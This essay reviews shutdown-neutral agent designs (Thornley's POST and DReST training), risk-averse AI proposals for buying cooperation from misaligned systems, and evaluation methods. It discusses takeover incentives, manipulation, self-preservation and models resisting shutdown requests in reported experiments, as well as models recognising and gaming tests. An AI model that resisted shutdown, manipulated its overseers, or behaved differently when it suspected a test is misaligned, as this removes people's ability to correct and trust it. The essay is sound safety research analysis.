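An ordinary maximiser expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips if it allows shutdown and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if it resists, so it resists. If a paperclip counts the same in short and long runs, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ compares 1 + 3 = 4 for allowing shutdown with 0 + 2 = 2 for resisting, so it allows shutdown.

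Raising the stakes would not change the neutral agent's choice. If the second step were worth 1,000 paperclips, the maximiser would expect 101 from allowing shutdown and 900 from resisting it. The neutral agent would compare 1,002 with 1,000 and still allow shutdown. It would allow shutdown even if blocking the button reduced output by only a hundredth of a paperclip, because resisting would then be slightly worse for both run lengths.

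This safety depends entirely on the gap being between different run lengths. The agent's goals are as bad as before, and it still pursues them as an expected-utility maximiser within each run length. If the gap were instead between red and blue paperclips, the agent would block the shutdown button to make more of either colour. A gap between run lengths would also fail if it closed when the stakes were high enough, which is when failure matters most.

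This argument covers every way of resisting shutdown only if resisting always makes the agent give up something it cares about. Thornley thinks it almost always does, because resistance takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. Developers could give the agent more to lose by resisting, for instance by training it to have even an inconsistent aversion to resistance or by refusing to trade with agents that resist.

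### Is the agent worth having?

The neutral agent ignores how its actions change its chance of being shut down, which its users care about a great deal. Thornley describes an agent that wants to increase its user's bank balance and can work or steal. Working earns $1 now, and stealing earns $2. If the agent is still running at the next step, it earns another $100 either way. The chance that it will still be running is 99% if it works and 1% if it steals. Working therefore earns $100 on average and stealing $3. The neutral agent steals, because that leaves the user a dollar richer whether or not it is shut down before the next step.

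In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad compares the POST-agent to someone who decides not to pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they will wish they had kept the money. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley considers a similar case, in which someone can pay a shady character to protect a parked car, and replies that such reasoning is a mistake only if the person prefers paying and keeping the windscreen intact to not paying and having it smashed. The POST-agent has no such preference between a short run and a long one.

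So the agent isn't making a mistake by its own preferences, but the user in the theft example still loses about $97 on average. Thornley accepts this drawback and points out that people can shut the agent down afterwards and retrain it to care about theft. That answer is reasonable when mistakes are small enough to correct, but it wouldn't help if the agent did something irreversible before anyone stopped it.

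Under-investment is less of a problem than it first appears, because the agent still invests when the return is high enough. Suppose it can either add $1 to the account now or invest and add $3 at the next step, with a 1% chance of shutdown in between. Under Neutrality+, with equal weight on short and long runs, the agent compares 1 + 1 for taking the dollar with 0 + 3 for investing, so it invests. If investing returned only $1.50, the agent would take the dollar, although investing would earn the user almost $1.49 on average.

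Developers could correct this by making gains in long runs count for more, so that the agent acts as if the chance of early shutdown were 1%. But it would still act on those odds when its operators were about to switch it off. Any fixed weighting will suit some jobs better than others.

Thorstad mainly objects that POST imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. In a grid where pressing a button extends the run, a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra time would bring. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss. The random choice should disappear outside training if Thornley is right that real options all cover the same run lengths. But a neutral agent still won't spend a minute explaining to a hasty operator why a job needs another hour if the only benefit is a longer run.

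Shutdown here means receiving a particular signal, so the agent can protect itself from other dangers. In Thornley's example, a rubbish-collecting robot can cross a busy road immediately, with an even chance of doing four units of work or none, or wait for the cars to pass and do three units for certain. Shutdown comes at the same time either way, so the robot compares an average of two units with three and waits.

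### When the agent might still resist

An agent can prevent its own shutdown without trying to. Thornley imagines one that builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the shutdown button. Moving the factory would mean making fewer paperclips, so Neutrality doesn't require the agent to move it. He suggests having several independent ways of shutting an agent down, so that it is unlikely to block all of them by chance.

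Manipulation is a harder case. POST gives the agent no reason to stop flattering people if flattery helps it get more steel for its factory, and those people may become less willing to shut it down. Having several off switches offers little protection if the same person controls them all. Thornley's proposal covers only shutdown, and he doesn't claim that it prevents manipulation for other purposes. An agent might also build helpers that resist shutdown on its behalf. Thornley expects exact copies to inherit the agent's neutrality, and thinks that training a different kind of helper would be difficult and easily noticed.

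Other problems arise because the agent evaluates each run length as if it were going to happen, even when it is very unlikely. Suppose surviving an attempt to resist shutdown would be evidence that the agent was powerful enough to make ten paperclips at the next step instead of two. Allowing shutdown still gives one paperclip in a short run and three in a long run, but resisting would now give none in a short run and ten in a long one. Neutrality doesn't settle which option the agent should choose. Under Neutrality+ with equal weights, the agent should resist, because resisting totals 10 and allowing shutdown totals 4.

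Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist shutdown would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, a feeble attempt yields 11 paperclips in a long run, so the agent prefers it to a determined one, but the feeble attempt raises the chance of a long run only from 10% to 10.01%. He adds that surviving without resisting would also be good news, since it would suggest that people are willing to let the agent work. These replies are plausible if attempts that use few resources are also weak, but they are less reassuring for a very capable agent, which might find one that works.

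A related problem, which Soares and colleagues called "managing the news", comes from commitments made in advance. Suppose a money-making agent will see the result of a coin toss at the first step. If the coin lands heads, the agent will be shut down after three steps with $2. If it lands tails, the agent has an 80% chance of being shut down after two steps with $2 and a 20% chance of reaching a third step and finishing with $5. Before the toss, the agent could build a robot that resists shutdown if the coin lands tails, which would raise its chance of reaching the third step in that case to 80%.

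The agent earns $2 in every two-step run, with or without the robot. But the robot makes the $5 outcomes more common in three-step runs, which raises their average from $2.50 to about $3.33. The agent therefore builds the robot if it is free. At a cost of $1, the averages fall to $1 and about $2.33, and an agent that weighs the two lengths equally doesn't build it. The break-even price is about 42 cents. So although this agent won't pay to resist after the coin lands, it may pay a little beforehand for a robot that will.

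### Would the agent keep these preferences?

Closing the preference gap between run lengths would remove the protection, and an agent has no obvious reason to keep the gap. A separate difficulty is that, in the coin example, the agent likes a plan before the toss that it would reject once it knew how the coin had landed. Thornley notes that neutral agents violate independence for this reason.

This matters because an agent can avoid the money pumps for gaps without acting against a preference, but it can't avoid the pumps for independence that way. Training the agent to stick to its plans therefore doesn't fully answer the worry that it will revise its preferences. Thornley acknowledges that if it revised them in the wrong direction, it would start resisting shutdown.

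He offers several reasons to think this won't happen often. The agent would probably find it difficult and resource-intensive to change its own preferences, and developers can make it more so. A neutral agent would also choose the method that used the fewest resources, and wouldn't use more to hide what it was doing from the people who could shut it down. If it could commit itself using very few resources, its best move would usually be to commit to shutting itself down at once unless it received the very best news, so almost all its longer runs would be unusually good ones. These are predictions about what resources future agents will need, and they are less secure than the theorem that derives Neutrality from POST.

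### Training an agent to choose at random

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation. If an agent can tell exactly what situation it is in, there is always a best policy with no randomness. To get random choices between run lengths, Thornley and colleagues use a reward that depends on something the agent can't observe.

The agent plays the same small grid many times, and each repeat is a "mini-episode". Its reward falls if it keeps choosing the same run length, but it can't see or remember which lengths it chose before. It therefore can't simply alternate between short and long. Thornley and colleagues call this Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. In mini-episode i, a coin of value c earns the agent

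λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the chosen length. Dividing by m prevents a long run from earning extra reward just because it has better coins.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the short run ten times in a row. Choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, while choosing the long run multiplies it by 0.9⁻⁵, or about 1.69. Since the agent can't count its earlier choices, it does best by choosing each length half the time and then collecting as many coins as it can. Thornley and colleagues prove that whenever there is more than one mini-episode, every policy that maximises expected reward has both properties to the greatest possible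 degree.

They measure these properties separately. Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of run length,

−Σ Pr(l)·log₂ Pr(l),

which for two lengths is 1 if the agent splits its choices evenly, about 0.47 if it splits them 90 to 10, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. In a grid with a coin worth 2 on the short run and one worth 4 on the long run, an agent that chooses each length half the time and always takes the coin scores 1 on both measures. An agent that always takes the 4 scores 1 for usefulness and 0 for neutrality.

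Thornley and colleagues trained the original coin-collecting agents with a basic algorithm called REINFORCE. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral, but each was tested only on the grid it had trained on.

### Do the results carry over to new situations?

Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks to handle grids they hadn't seen before. They used 976 grids for training and 200 for testing, none of which was a rotated or reflected copy of a training grid. Each agent trained for 100 million steps with one of two standard algorithms, PPO or A2C. On the test grids, the agents scored as follows:

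| Training algorithm | Usefulness | Neutrality | Usefulness compared with ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 | 11% higher |
| A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 | 18% higher |

Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices helped by keeping the agents from fitting the training grids too closely. The usefulness scores show that neutrality needn't make an agent worse at collecting coins within a run, but they don't count the coins lost by ending a run early, which are the subject of Thorstad's complaint. In a single grid with two run lengths, a neutrality score of 0.75 would mean choosing one of them about 79% of the time, so these agents' choices are some way from an even split.

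The small language model that Cullen and colleagues fine-tuned came much closer, with a neutrality of 0.96. But its test prompts were similar to its training prompts, and each listed five possible actions. The prompts also offered a choice between guaranteed run lengths, which a deployed agent is supposed never to face. Testing for the property that matters for safety requires checking whether the model will give something up to change the chance of shutdown.

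Cullen and colleagues ran this kind of test on two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models were in a setting unlike their training and could give something up to influence when they were shut down.

| | Qwen, before training | Qwen, after training | Llama, before training | Llama, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
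| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

This is encouraging, since the training never directly taught the models to refuse to pay. But Neutrality requires the probability of paying to be zero whenever paying brings no other benefit. With ordinary sampling, Qwen still pays to influence shutdown about three times in ten. The figures for the most likely choice look better because a 30% chance of paying doesn't count as a failure when another option is more likely. The step from POST to Neutrality assumes a competent agent, and these models evidently don't meet that assumption reliably.

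Nobody has yet reported training a frontier agent this way, so it is unclear how the method would affect one that works for hours with tools. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such training. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software tasks and gave seven current models a tool for checking whether each request was genuine. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the source of the tasks. The worst result was 11.7%, for the open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks. Without a way to verify requests, Qwen's failure rate on those tasks rose to 47.5%, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23%.

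These rates support Thorstad's view that one should find out why agents resist before making large sacrifices to prevent it. Some of the failures came from doubts about who had sent the request, which a verification tool can reduce and POST doesn't address. In others, the model gave priority to the task or to finishing work that was nearly done. On real developer conversations, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

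In the two sets of benchmark tasks, most of the models that failed to comply simply issued the next command. Biyani and colleagues left it to the model to stop, so carrying on took no extra effort. The argument for POST relies on resistance using up resources that the agent could have used for its goals, so it doesn't clearly apply when the agent can resist just by continuing to work. Even a perfectly neutral agent would therefore need either a switch that works without its cooperation or separate training to stop when asked.

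## Do bounded or risk-averse preferences make an agent safer?

POST is meant to make an agent safe by giving it preferences that violate expected utility theory. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which Thornley wrote with the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes a safeguard that is consistent with the theory. Developers would train AI systems to be risk-averse in resources, so that each additional dollar or hour of computing time matters less to them than the last. If a system still ended up with bad goals, people could pay it to cooperate, and it would prefer a small but likely payment to a gamble on taking over the world.

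Developers would still aim first for systems that follow instructions, with risk aversion as a failsafe. The payments would be real, and the AI could choose how to spend them, subject to safety checks.

### The price of cooperation

Suppose an AI cares only about paperclips and thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it practically unlimited resources. If the rebellion fails, it gets nothing. The AI also thinks that if it cooperates, there is a 51% chance that people will give it what they promised, and otherwise it gets nothing.

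If this AI values every unit of resources equally, people have to promise it more than half of all the resources a takeover would bring (W), even if it trusts them completely. At 51% trust, the share rises to about 98%, because the promised amount x must satisfy 0.51x > 0.5W. People wouldn't want to give up that much, the AI could use what it received to seize the rest, and it probably wouldn't believe the offer anyway.

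Forethought recommends aiming for constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), in which utility depends on wealth w as follows:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

The constant α sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. With α = 0.01 per dollar, utility is 0 at $0, 0.63 at $100 and 0.99 at $500, and it never reaches 1. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success can therefore be worth at most 0.5 to the agent, however much it would win. Cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), so the agent prefers to cooperate when

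1 − e^(−0.01x) > 0.5/0.51,

which means that e^(−0.01x) < 1/51, and so x > 100 × ln 51 ≈ $393.18.

Forethought puts the price at about $394, the present value of everything the AI expects to earn. If the AI discounts future money by 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is enough. Forethought suggests paying tens or even thousands of times more, partly as a margin for error and partly because future AI systems may have interests that matter morally.

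More generally, if p is the chance of payment and q is the chance of a successful rebellion, the price is at most (1/α) × ln(p/(p − q)). An AI that was 90% sure of its payment would cooperate for about $81. At 50.1% it would take $622, and at 50% no sum would be sure to be enough, because a rebellion would be just as likely to succeed and could always win more. Whether the AI accepts the deal therefore depends much more on how far it trusts that it will be paid than on the amount offered.

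### What small gambles can't show

An AI can be far less risk-averse than this and still be affordable. With α = 0.000001, the agent is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so it would give up only about 50 cents in expectation to avoid the risk. In the rebellion case, its price is 1,000,000 × ln 51, or about $3.9 million. Forethought converts this to a wage of roughly $1,000 a day and argues that a superintelligent system's work would be worth much more.

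Anyone who tested this agent with ordinary sums would conclude that it was risk-neutral. Testers could also make the opposite mistake. The table compares this agent with some from earlier sections, including the risk-weighted agent, which values every dollar equally but squares the chance of improving on the worst outcome. The last column gives the payment that would lead each agent to give up a 50% chance of takeover when it thinks it is 51% likely to be paid.

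| Agent | Obeys expected utility theory? | $40 for sure, or a 50% chance of $100? | Price of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Yes | The gamble | 98% of all resources |
| Square-root utility | Yes | The $40 | 96% of all resources |
| Risk-weighted | No | The $40 | 96% of all resources |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | Yes | The $40 | About $393 |
| CARA, α = 0.000001 | Yes | The gamble | About $3.9 million |

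The square-root agent looks cautious over $40, but its utility is unbounded, so a large enough prize can always tempt it. It cooperates only if 0.51√x > 0.5√W, which means x > (0.5/0.51)²W, or about 0.96W. The risk-weighted agent squares the probabilities instead, which gives the same threshold.

An evaluator who offered only the $40 choice would group the cheapest agent in the table with two that nobody could afford. The evaluator needs to know whether the agent's utility levels off at a sum that people could pay. A bounded utility function would be useless if α were so small that the price came to most of the world's wealth. Only gambles with very large prizes can reveal where utility levels off, and nobody can actually offer those prizes.

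### No violation to find

Both CARA agents satisfy all four axioms, and so does the risk-neutral agent that would need 98% of everything, so all three would pass a perfect test for violations. The risk-weighted agent would fail, but it would need exactly as much to be bought off as the square-root agent, which would pass. Counting violations therefore doesn't help an evaluator judge this kind of safety.

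Forethought sees it as an advantage that a CARA agent obeys the axioms, because the usual money pumps don't work on it and it therefore doesn't need to revise its preferences to avoid losses. Rank-dependent utility doesn't offer this protection, as we saw when the risk-weighted agent was willing to pay $1.25 to avoid a later trade.

If an agent both had a bounded utility function and squared probabilities, then with α = 0.01 the price of its cooperation would fall from $393 to about $325. That saving is small, and the agent might have a reason to abandon these preferences.

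A cautious agent also has a reason to accept gambles it would otherwise refuse if it expects to face many of them. Suppose a coin toss wins $100 or loses $60. The risk-weighted agent values one toss at −60 + 0.25 × 160 = −$20, so it refuses. But 100 independent tosses have an expected gain of $2,000 and only about a 0.6% chance of an overall loss. The agent values that package at roughly $1,550, so it accepts.

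A CARA agent never faces this conflict. It accepts a gamble X only if the average value of e^(−αX) is below 1. With α = 0.01, a single toss gives

0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 × e^(0.6) ≈ 1.095,

so the agent refuses. For independent gambles these averages multiply, and the package of 100 comes to 1.095^100, which is far above 1. If the agent would refuse each gamble alone, it also refuses any number of them together.

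The same arithmetic addresses a worry about many copies of an AI, which might each face one gamble, care about their combined winnings and expect one another to choose alike. Under many forms of risk aversion, they would all prefer that everyone gambled. Forethought, drawing on work by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, argues that copies with CARA preferences wouldn't. This argument covers only independent gambles, whereas copies that rebelled together would face a single gamble, possibly with better odds.

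CARA agents also stay equally cautious as they grow richer. Existing wealth w multiplies the average of e^(−αX) by the same factor, e^(−αw), for every option, so their ranking doesn't change. The square-root agent prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 when it has nothing, but prefers the gamble when it has $1,000.

These arguments remove several reasons for an agent to abandon caution, but they don't show that it will stay cautious. Forethought concedes that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe seems unwise, and that real systems can only approximate CARA. Approximations might be exploitable, but Forethought replies that an AI can't fix its computational limits by changing its preferences. That is a fair answer for calculation errors, but it is less convincing for a system that is cautious only in some contexts, since such a system might well notice the inconsistency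 and resolve it in favour of risk.

Satisficing, or accepting anything good enough, resembles bounded utility but offers less protection. Suppose a satisficer uses the CARA function with α = 0.01 and accepts any option with an expected utility of at least 0.4. Rebelling scores 0.5 and cooperating for $394 scores just over 0.5, so the satisficer may choose either. A larger payment wouldn't help, because rebellion would still be good enough. A maximiser whose utility rises steadily up to $400 and then stays flat would do better. It obeys the axioms. If people offer it $400, it picks whichever option is more likely to bring in that much.

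### When payment isn't enough

Some AI systems may be almost certain that they could take over. If an AI puts its chance of success at 99.9% and its chance of being paid at 99%, a large enough takeover prize will outweigh any payment. Bounded utility makes this worse in one respect, because people can't make up for the AI's lack of trust by offering a larger payment.

Forethought accepts that the method wouldn't restrain such a system, but points to the weaker systems that will probably come first, including the same system earlier in its training. These weaker systems would have to consider that an apparent opportunity might be a test and that monitors might be watching. People could pay them to reveal bad goals, find security flaws or help align their successors. The protection is therefore temporary, and its value depends on how much people achieve while it lasts.

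Outsiders find it harder to hire the AI if it trusts its developers more than it trusts them. If it thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay $394 and a stranger is at most 50% likely to pay, the stranger can't win it over even by offering the whole universe. Forethought therefore wants developers to pay reliably from the start, make public commitments and keep certain channels free of fake offers.

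An agent can also be too cautious. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With a risk aversion of α = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09, so it cooperates. With α = 0.1, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 and stealing 0.63, so it steals.

Even the agent with α = 0.01 would steal if it could get much more than $70 with the same certainty. Raising the payment wouldn't stop it, because cooperation is never worth more than 0.51 to an agent that is only 51% sure of being paid. If it were 99% sure of its $394, however, it would steal only if it could get more than $394. An AI that people can cheaply deter from rebellion may therefore still commit petty theft unless its pay is almost guaranteed.

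The utility function has a ceiling but no floor, which creates a further danger. Forethought imagines an AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones, with each red paperclip cancelling out a blue one. At α = 0.01, an outcome with 2,000 red paperclips has a utility of about −485 million. The AI would give up a near-certainty of endless blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome. It might therefore want to take over to prevent disasters.

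Forethought replies that such an AI cares almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of disaster, which only a successful takeover would prevent. If the AI rebels, the chance of disaster falls to 10%. If it cooperates, the chance stays at 20%, but in 51% of those cases the AI has $394 to spend on blue paperclips, which makes the disaster only about 2% as bad by the AI's lights. Cooperating is then as bad as a 9.998% chance of the full disaster, which is slightly better than 10%, so the AI still cooperates.

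Higher pay would widen the margin slightly. But the argument assumes the AI could still receive and spend its wages in a disaster, which may not be true of the disasters it fears most. Forethought warns developers not to combine CARA with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare, because an AI with both might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent an even worse future. An AI that mainly wanted to follow instructions would be less dangerous, since the outcomes it most wanted to avoid would be serious acts of disobedience.

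### What people might give up

A risk-neutral AI might attempt a takeover it expected to fail, and a failed attempt would be a clear warning. A risk-averse AI would probably wait. If nobody offered it a deal, or it was too cautious to accept one, people might not discover its goals until it was strong enough to be nearly sure of winning.

Deals could provide some of the missing evidence. An experimenter could give an AI $1,000, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity and promise not to punish it for doing something else. If the AI spent the money on its own projects, its disobedience would reveal something about what it wanted. This would probably alarm the public less than a failed takeover, but relying on failed takeovers for warnings means accepting the risk that one succeeds. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts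 succeeded would be almost 10%.

Forethought argues that cautious agents need not be worse workers, even for a user who wants the highest average profit and so doesn't want an AI that avoids every risk. The AI would be risk-averse about its own wealth, and its employers can design its pay to encourage risk-taking on their behalf, as hedge funds do with their traders.

Suppose an AI with α = 0.01 manages money for a risk-neutral employer. It can earn the employer a sure $40,000 or take a 50% chance of earning $100,000. If the AI is paid $22 for a profit of $40,000 and $69 for a profit of $100,000, its utilities are about 0.2 and 0.5. The gamble's expected utility is then about 0.25, which is more than the 0.2 from the sure profit, so the AI takes the gamble, as its employer would want. For this to work, the employer must know roughly how risk-averse the AI is and be able to measure the results.

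Payment might also persuade a misaligned AI to do its best on work it would rather sabotage. In one of Forethought's examples, a task would reduce an AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe to do it, while a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would want $1.99. Paying for safety research is harder, because people may not be able to tell good work from bad. Forethought suggests deferring part of the payment until they can. If that took five years, the $394 would rise to about $633 for an AI that discounted future money by 10% a year.

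### Does caution carry over to high stakes?

Developers can train an AI on small gambles, but they need it to be cautious when the whole world is at stake. Forethought expects risk aversion to be easier to instil than good values, because trainers can check each choice against a formula and a wide range of α would work. It also notes that GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices after one pass through 32 examples.

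Forethought wants developers to train with real money, since an AI trained to be cautious about a made-up score might still be reckless about resources. One of its methods pays the AI during ordinary reinforcement learning and sizes each payment so that every point of reward raises the AI's utility by the same amount. For an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with α = 0.01 and 0.1 of utility per point, the first point would earn $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth $69.31. The behavior that gets the most reward on average then also gives the agent the highest expected utility.

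The drawback of this match is that an AI that ignored the money and pursued only reward would do equally well in training, so the reward gives the AI no reason to care about its wages. Developers would have to find out separately whether it cared about them.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested several simpler methods with hypothetical money. They trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then gave them choices with far larger prizes. In each question, they asked the model to imagine being an artificial agent with its own bank account. In the high-stakes questions, the option labelled "cooperate" was the best choice for a CARA agent with α = 0.01, and "rebel" was a riskier option with a higher average payout.

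At the highest stakes, the small model Qwen3-8B chose to cooperate at these rates:

| Training | Cooperation at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating worked answers | About 70% |
| Imitating worked answers, some with tied options | About 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adding a "risk-averse" direction to the model's internal activity | 39% |

This is substantial generalisation, since the stakes grew by 98 orders of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. But the best versions of Qwen3-8B still chose to rebel about a third of the time, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method isn't yet a reliable failsafe. They also trained a model to score answers, and it ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of pairs, so recognising the cautious answer is evidently much easier than choosing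 it consistently.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make caution part of a model's character. They wrote twelve versions of a "constitution", a list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained a copy of the model for each. This copy answered questions without seeing the constitution. A second, fixed copy had the constitution in its prompt and computed the probability it would have given to each word of those answers. Training moved the first copy's probabilities towards the second's. The training questions were open-ended decisions, such as whether to leave a stable job for a better-paid one, and none used the test's format of options with listed probabilities.

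The table shows how often each model chose to cooperate, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes.

| Model | Before training | After training on its best constitution | With that constitution in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% |

All four models could act cautiously when told to, but only the Gemma models largely internalized the trait. Dhoot and colleagues chose each model's best constitution using these same scores, so the third column somewhat overstates performance. Across all twelve constitutions, the Gemma models averaged about 77% and 69%. Statements about what the model is like worked better than instructions for particular situations.

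The highest-scoring model was also far too risk-averse. Dhoot and colleagues gave it 64 gambles that were only just worth taking at α = 0.01, and it refused every one. When they asked how much of a budget to risk, it typically answered zero, although the right answer was usually about 13%. It often replied in a couple of tokens, without doing the calculation its constitution required. It seems to have learned to avoid risk in general, and such excessive risk aversion could make petty theft attractive.

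Both Qwen models trained on worked answers failed in a different way. When Dhoot and colleagues replaced the menu of options with an open question about a budget, the models usually staked all of it. Models can therefore score well on gambles in a familiar format without having learned a general attitude to risk.

Character training also changed something that nobody was aiming at. On all four models, it increased the preference for "myopic reward", meaning a smaller reward now over a larger one later. These are the average shares of short-sighted answers:

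| Model | Before training | After training, average of twelve constitutions | After training on an unrelated character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 68% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 72% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25% | 43% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% | 26% | 6% |

The unrelated character looks after a small town's mineral collection and has no stated views on risk. Training on this character also made the Qwen models more short-sighted, so the training method probably caused part of their change. In the Gemma models, most of the change seems to come from the constitutions' content.

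Short-sightedness isn't clearly bad for safety, because an agent that cares less about the distant future has less reason to gather power. But it weakens an offer to pay for research years later. An AI that discounted future money by 50% a year would want nearly $3,000 in five years in place of $394 today. People could still afford that, but they would need to know the AI's discount rate to make the right offer. The other side effects were smaller or less consistent, and Dhoot and colleagues found little change in general ability.

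None of these models stood to gain or lose anything, and many had learned to work through a CARA formula before answering. A system with bad goals that understood its situation could do the same calculation in a test and ignore it when it had a real chance to take over. Forethought hopes to instil caution before a system can deceive its trainers in this way. The experiments measure only what models choose in hypothetical situations, so they don't test whether caution instilled this early would lead an AI to accept a real payment when it could take more.

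## How can an evaluator tell a real preference from noise?

A model that answered questions at random would often look irrational. If it chose once between each pair of three options, its choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time. On Allais's two questions, it would violate independence half the time. These violations would reveal nothing about the model's preferences. So before deciding whether a violation is dangerous or reassuring, an evaluator has to rule out simpler explanations, such as random answering.

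### Where false violations come from

Language models usually choose each word at random from a range of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. An evaluator should therefore ask each question many times, and count a cycle only if the model reliably makes all three choices in it. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem, because the model then gives its most likely answer nearly every time, which makes a 51% leaning look like a firm preference. Nottingham adds in *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions* that answers can vary between runs even when every setting stays the same.

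Many models also favour an option because of where it appears. Evaluators usually put each option first in half the trials, but averaging over the two orders can make a model falsely appear to have a preferential gap. A model that always picks the first option will choose A in 50 of 100 trials, even after A is improved. Reporting the two orders separately reveals this bias, because the model chooses A in every trial in one order and in none in the other.

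Wording can also affect a model's choices. Nottingham uses Daniel Paleka's distinction between strong preferences, which persist when the context and phrasing change, and weak ones, which show up in averages but flip under different conditions. *Utility Engineering* (2025) checked for this by repeating its questions in seven languages and with altered punctuation, spacing and spelling. The models' rankings stayed closely correlated. That rules out some superficial effects, but a translated question still frames the choice the same way.

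Some reversals are arithmetic mistakes. An even chance of $40 or $100 is worth $70 on average, and a three-quarter chance of $100 is worth $75. A model that got one of these averages wrong might appear to violate independence. The evaluator can ask the model to calculate the averages in a separate conversation, or repeat the choice with easier numbers. But stating the averages in the question may prompt the model to maximise them, which would hide a real aversion to risk. Letting the model reason before it answers can also help. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar found that this made the GPT-5.4 models they tested more consistent.

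A model may also answer a different question from the one the evaluator meant. Suppose the evaluator asks whether it would prefer that a stranger's life is saved or that it receives $30. If the model treats these as two pieces of news, it might pick the $30, since doctors save strangers every day. But if it thinks its answer decides what happens, picking the $30 means letting the stranger die. The evaluator should therefore state in each option what happens to both the stranger and the money. Control questions with one obviously better option help catch other misreadings.

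It is sensible to offer "can't decide" as an answer, but models may not use it. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.2 and the open-weights model OSS-120B had to work out which of two bundles someone would prefer. On 60 comparisons that the person's stated preferences did not settle, the models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide". They got all the matching comparisons with a clear winner right. The test used someone else's preferences, but a model that overlooks gaps in those may well overlook gaps in its own.

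*Mind the Gap* (2026) adds "Equal" and "Depends" to the two actions in each dilemma and reports how often models choose them. "Equal" suggests indifference, but "Depends" could mean a gap in the model's preferences or just a request for more information. Repeated choices are better evidence of a model's preferences than either label.

### Models that suspect a test

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs that six open-weights models could tell tests from ordinary use. In each model, they found a pattern of internal activity that partly separated benchmark questions from real users' messages. It scored above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when each model answered 1,000 honesty-test questions three times, a judge saw no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of its answers. The internal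 signal barely helped predict which answers would mention a test.

A transcript that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't recognise one. Frequent mentions are also a problem. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

It is less clear whether this awareness changes behaviour. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), when Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress talk of being tested, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which similar interventions had effects that varied in size and direction across models. *A Calibrated Instrument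 for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

Evaluators can at least remove suspicious transcripts and check whether the result still holds. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compares cues in users' messages with cues in tool outputs. A judge flagged 2.7% of the transcripts with user cues and 0.9% of those with tool cues. Removing the flagged transcripts changed the difference between the two cue types by at most 0.002 for any model.

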